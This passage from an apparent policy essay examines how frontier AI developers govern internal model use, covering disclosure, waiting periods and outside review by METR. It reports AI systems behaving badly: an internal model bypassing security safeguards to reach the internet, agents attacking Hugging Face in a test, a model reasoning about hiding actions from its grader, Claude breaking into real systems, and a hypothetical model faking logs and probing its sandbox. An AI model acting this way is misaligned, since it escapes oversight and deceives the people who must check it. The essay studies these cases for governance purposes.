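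Lawmakers can deal with most of this by setting thresholds, as California does with computing power and revenue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork and letting a company write one analysis for a group of similar models. Very few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so duties that apply only to the most capable models would mostly fall on rich companies.

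Some costs are also automatically lower for small users. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring, described below, takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a laboratory that runs a model for an hour a day would pay far less for monitoring than a company that runs thousands of copies around the clock. But a small laboratory may need much of the same engineering as a large one to isolate a model from the internet.

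Size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. A small company can build a specialised biology model with far less computing power than a chatbot needs, and its customers may not notice that the model can also be used to make a virus more dangerous. It would be better to base duties for such models on test results than on revenue, and to help small developers pay for the tests.

By contrast, a university that only downloads a published model adds little risk, because anyone else can download the same file. If it retrains the model on data about dangerous viruses, it knows more about the result than the original developer does. On Barrett and colleagues' principle, it should then be responsible for its changes.

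### Research, ordinary work and missing filters

A company can go from researching a model to relying on it for ordinary work without ever deciding to. Engineers try the model on a few files, then let it edit the files, then stop checking every edit. Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no single moment that anyone would call deployment. This complicates the rule many people would favor, which exempts research from the heavier duties and applies them once a company relies on a model for ordinary work.

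OpenAI's experience shows the risk of basing safeguards on such categories. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools.

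OpenAI has since changed the rule to require monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tool use is a better dividing line than the one between research and work, because engineers can disagree about whether a project is an experiment but can usually tell whether the model has access to a browser. The new rule also leaves room for harmless research on models that can only answer questions.

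The other difficulty is that internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. The usual defence is that a company knows its employees and controls the computers, and that some research is impossible if the model keeps refusing. This is reasonable but incomplete, because employees can often do things that customers can't, such as rewriting a model's standing instructions or connecting it to other models. A single resentful employee or badly written instruction could lead a very capable model to do something harmful.

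So a company that removes the filters for its staff should have to replace them with other safeguards, such as logs that somebody reads, limits on who can change the instructions, and a second person's approval for risky jobs. This is the substitution view again, and its weakness is that a company could call almost anything a substitute. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, whose own staff would judge whether the new safeguards are as good as the old ones. This view needs outside inspectors more than the other two do, because anyone can test whether a public chatbot refuses a dangerous question, but testing internal safeguards requires access to the company.

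### What three companies require of themselves

The leading developers already have different rules for internal use and for release. The table compares their main commitments.

| Company | Before or during internal use | At or before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A review before internal deployment; a public risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model adds significant new risks of certain kinds | A public risk analysis for a significantly more capable model; protection against help with chemical and biological weapons |
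| OpenAI | Security controls at High; safeguards throughout development at Critical | Safeguards against misuse at High, after a review by senior staff |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case for large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research | A safety case for models that reach any relevant threshold |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, but only those internal models that could bring significantly greater risks from sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems or from the automation of research. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is always included. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier in these areas, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so its staff may have been using the model for weeks before the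 analysis appears.

Knowledge of biological weapons isn't on the list for internal models. If Larch's developer had the same policy, Larch's skill in virology wouldn't by itself require a public analysis until the company released the model. This is sensible if the company trusts its engineers, but a thief or a malicious employee could still misuse the model.

Anthropic's policy becomes much stricter on paper once AI can replace all of the company's researchers or roughly double the pace of progress. That stage isn't remote, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The policy says that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, should then be unable to use the models to cause a catastrophe.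 But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 the company replaced that approach with one that promises less, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but the change shows that a voluntary rule offers little assurance once following it becomes burdensome.

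OpenAI's written framework focuses on release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, says that a model that reaches High in biology always needs security controls, but needs safeguards against misuse only if people outside the company will use it. A model that reaches High in hacking probably also needs protection against its own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model that reaches High in improving AI needs only security controls, which seems like little protection against the risk most closely tied to internal use.

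The commentary also notes that OpenAI hadn't specified what it would do at the Critical threshold. This became urgent on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and tightened the isolation of models that run code. Its monitoring system should now raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

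These rules apply to a model with no customers, and OpenAI says they have caused great cost and delay. They came after an accident and may not have been enough. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

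Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on deployment. Before launching a model that reaches a relevant threshold, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. In September 2025 it said it would extend these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up or automate AI research. This extension comes closest to treating internal use like a release, but it covers only one kind of danger.

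All three companies have moved towards the substitution view. They still reserve most protection against misuse for models with outside users, but they have added security, monitoring or review for models that have no outside users. They differ most on timing. OpenAI now requires monitoring while it trains a model, Google DeepMind reviews large-scale internal use, and Anthropic can publish its analysis after internal use has begun.

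These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California requires large developers to follow the ones they publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law. A company that keeps its stricter promises in a separate document may be trying to limit which of them a regulator can enforce, but it may also want a single document for lawyers to read.

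### A wait before a model helps build its successor

The rules described so far depend on who can use a model and how closely someone monitors it. Amodei has proposed limiting what a company may do with a new model, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow capability improvements so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The November essay outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider control over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

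Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It has delayed the full internal deployment of one model as well. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused general release of new frontier models.

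Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself, with 14-day waits that add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

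These results depend on a model of events nobody has seen, so the exact numbers don't deserve much trust, but the reason behind them is convincing. A company that can't use its newest model for a fortnight still has its second newest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

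The 14-day wait seems more useful for testing than for slowing development. A company can use it to check whether a model cheats or hides things before the model works on its successor's code and data. But 14 days is short even for testing, since it includes only ten working days, half of what the EU's Code of Practice recommends for evaluators before a release. The testing is also worth much less if the company has already decided to go ahead on the fifteenth day.

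A legal version would also have to define its terms more precisely. A company that retrains its models every day could dispute when training ended, or whether a small improvement advances the frontier. The wait applies only to research on capabilities, so staff could presumably use the new model for safety work at once. But some work serves both purposes. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code makes the next model safer and also gets it finished sooner.

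Anthropic chose a much shorter period than its chief executive recommends for everyone, and competition is the obvious explanation. According to Lotz, both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. If only one company waits 90 days, it may lose customers to another that doesn't, whereas a law would delay them both. This supports legislation more than it supports letting each company choose its own waiting period.

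If Larch's developer had to wait 60 days, its engineers could spend the time checking whether Larch fakes its logs or tests the limits of its sandbox. While only employees can use Larch, the developer would need to know which of them had asked about viruses and why, but it wouldn't need to build a filter to block such questions from the public. When the 50 companies get access, the developer would have to add checks on those companies' staff, and it should keep monitoring its own.

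## What must be disclosed when few people have access

If Larch's developer waits 60 days before using Larch to build a successor, its engineers may discover in that time that Larch fakes its logs. Nobody outside the company will learn this unless the company tells them. What the company should have to disclose, and how soon, depends on what outsiders could do with the information.

### Four audiences

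Suppose only the developer and its 50 partner companies can use a model called Larch. Before the partners connect it to their own systems, they need to be told things such as which faults the developer already knows about, which safeguards it has switched off and what it logs. They also need to hear about changes, because a bank that tested Larch in March can't rely on the results in May if the model may have changed. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at six developers and found that most weren't open enough about which version of a model people were using or which filters ran on top of it.

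Outside evaluators need the most detail because their job is to find out whether the company is wrong. They need the model itself, preferably with and without its safeguards, along with the company's test results and records of what the model has done in-house. They need all this while the company can still change its plans.

Government officials can warn a power company or go to court to stop a test, so they need to know early that a dangerous model exists, what it can do and how well the developer protects its weights. They also need to hear about serious incidents within days, but they don't need every log.

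The public needs less technical detail than officials do and can usually wait longer for it. But people need to know that the model exists, roughly what it can do, what has gone wrong, and whether anyone independent has checked, so that they can judge whether the company and the officials are doing their jobs.

### Whether people who can't use a model need less information

The argument for telling outsiders less is that much disclosure exists to help people use something safely or decide not to use it, as a drug's leaflet does for patients. Writing for the public also takes staff time that could go into testing. Anthropic accepted a little of this reasoning for Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) describes tests of ordinary conversation, such as how the model treats a distressed user, as less relevant when so few people would have access, but still includes the results in an appendix.

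This reasoning applies to instructions for users but not to information about dangers. The dairy in Fresno that lost its refrigeration had never used Larch, so its owner didn't need a user guide but had good reason to want somebody outside the company to know about the test.

Restricting access also removes the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public release produces. Suppose a fault in Larch appears once in 100,000 conversations. A public service with a million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily, and somebody would probably post it online. Partners who have 1,000 conversations a day between them would see it about once in 100 days, so they would probably miss it in the first six weeks. The developer may use Larch far more than its partners do and see the fault often, but then only the developer would know about it.

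Inviting a few researchers doesn't fully replace those signals, because the developer chooses whom to invite. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. Developers' terms of service also let them suspend researchers who were testing a model for faults, and none of the six shared information about how people used their models. Some companies now give evaluators much deeper access, but the developer still usually decides who gets it.

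A developer with few users can reasonably write fewer instructions, but it should disclose more about the model's abilities, tests and incidents than it would for a similar public model, because nobody else can provide that information.

### The system card for Mythos Preview

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and how it tested them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, was the first it had published for a model without making that model generally available. The card is about 245 pages long and covers hacking, weapons, misbehaviour and the model's possible welfare. In it, Anthropic also disclosed problems it had found in its safety processes after staff had started using the model. Anthropic wrote that it was important to document the model and learn from it while developing the next ones.

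Anthropic probably wasn't entirely free to choose whether to publish. It had given the model to partners, which counts as deployment under California's SB 53, so the law required some kind of public report. But it required only summaries, and the card contains much more.

Some of the most useful material concerns versions of the model that no partner had access to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. In one training episode, the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the grader, but didn't write that reasoning where people would normally look. A card that described only the final version could have left this out.

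Anthropic also had to correct what it had published. It removed from the card a quotation that had come from a different model. Three days after publishing a companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it amended the text to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. That difference matters a lot to anyone relying on the monitoring. If the document had been a confidential memo, its readers might never have learned of the correction.

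Readers can't check everything in the published material. Mythos Preview was a larger jump in ability than most earlier releases, and if AI helped produce that jump, the next one might come sooner. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that human researchers were responsible. Anthropic's most direct evidence was its interviews with those researchers, but this was also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

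### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Anthropic was worried enough that the model might damage internal systems to hold a 24-hour review first, which it had never done before. The company deserves credit for the review and for disclosing it, but the law did not require it to show the result to anyone outside Anthropic before staff began using the model.

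Anthropic's Risk Report from the same month, which METR reviewed in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, didn't cover Mythos Preview. California's confidential summaries might not have covered it either, because six weeks of internal use can begin and end between two quarterly summaries.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites the Mythos gap as a reason to tie reporting to events instead of the calendar. The paper, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a report for each time a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In it, the company would argue that this use is safe.

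The report would cover two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses it. For each, the company would assess means, motive and opportunity. For Mythos Preview, the means would have included its hacking skill. Signs of deception in tests would have been evidence about motive, and opportunity would have depended on which systems the model could reach and who was monitoring it.

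The company could usually limit the report to its most capable or riskiest internal model, and a single format would suit the rules in California, New York and the EU. Evidence about insiders would go mainly to regulators in confidence, which seems right, since publishing how an employee might steal the weights would make the theft easier.

If Anthropic had followed this proposal, it would have written a report on Mythos Preview in February. The proposal is weak because the company decides whether a new model is "substantially" more capable and then writes the argument for its own decision. A regulator who receives the report still needs someone to check it against the evidence.

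### What METR saw and what readers didn't

METR has done this several times at Anthropic, and the terms have kept changing. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

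They agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They had much less confidence in the safeguards, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they believed that its monitoring was weaker than someone who read only that version would think.

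METR's next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, was more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

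Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased internal models are included. So to understand how fast the whole field was moving, the public needed information about models it couldn't use.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so they could only list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks.

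Readers can still follow the argument from test scores. Its main estimate is 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The reasons METR settled near two instead of closer to the bottom of that range aren't visible to readers, and METR accepts that readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

METR published a shorter companion the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than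 too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't exactly false. But it left out how uncertain that guess was, which readers most needed to know so close to the point where the company's policy becomes stricter.

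Preparing evidence for an outsider can also uncover things the company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth in August because collecting transcripts for METR led it to a set its search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

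### Attackers, rivals and trade secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training.

The worry about attackers is a good reason to withhold an unpatched flaw, a working way around a filter or a map of the gaps in a company's monitoring, but a poor reason to hide that a model exists, when staff began using it or how many times it has escaped from a test. News of a powerful model may attract thieves, but Anthropic accepted that risk when it announced Mythos Preview. Even on monitoring, a company can often publish its conclusion without the details. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the monitoring looked weaker than it had seemed, without printing the examples.

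Anthropic's main defense of its November redactions was that the details could show other developers how to go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this argument while accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument has merit, because if AI is advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up, it would be perverse to publish ways to speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. The argument also doesn't explain the August wording, since an admission by Anthropic that its speed-up might exceed two would not have helped a rival train a better model.

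Trade secrets are a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to withhold it from everyone. Companies already show secrets to auditors and tax officials. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Congress has the power to act on the evidence, though it would need staff who could interpret it and keep it secret. The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody could say who should hold the full text, and Congress would have to decide who should hold these documents before asking for them.

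### Comparing the ways to withhold information

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with reasons | Only the company, unless a reviewer gets the full text | Whether the reasons are honest and the missing passages matter |
| Confidential filing | Officials | Whether the filing matches the company's data |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, but later | Decisions the company makes in the meantime |
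| Independent verification | The evaluators | Anything the company declines to show them |

A developer's stated reason for a redaction is much more credible if someone else has read the missing passage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the full text with METR, which reviewed the redactions in the public version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, about AI agents inside four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers learn from such a statement whether the redactions matter to the conclusions, and no secrets are revealed, but evaluators can make it only if their agreement with the company allows it.

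Confidential filing gets information to officials while they can still act on it, and the August report suggests that companies are franker in private. However, a company that is wrong about its own model will pass the mistake on to officials, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify what a company writes.

Delayed disclosure works for facts that become less sensitive with time, such as a flaw that users have since patched or the date when staff first used a model, but not for warnings. By the time Anthropic disclosed its internal use of Mythos Preview, it was too late for outsiders to object, though they could still learn from it. A delay also needs a fixed end date, or the company can keep extending it.

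Independent verification comes closest to testing whether a company is right, but so far the company sets the terms. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days with the model, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion about that division, so readers know only that no outsider has checked it.

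The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already argued that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people are too close socially to the companies they assess, and Anthropic can take away any authority it gives them. METR's own disclosures support part of this. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. But METR also published two reviews that were awkward for Anthropic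 within about two weeks, which suggests that it is at least some check. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because only a law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw.

An evaluator's findings also go out of date. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

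These arrangements work better together. An evaluator who can read a confidential filing can tell the public whether the published version leaves out something important, and can do so quickly if the agreement sets a deadline. Anthropic published its Risk Report in August, but readers did not learn until 5 November that the private version was less certain.
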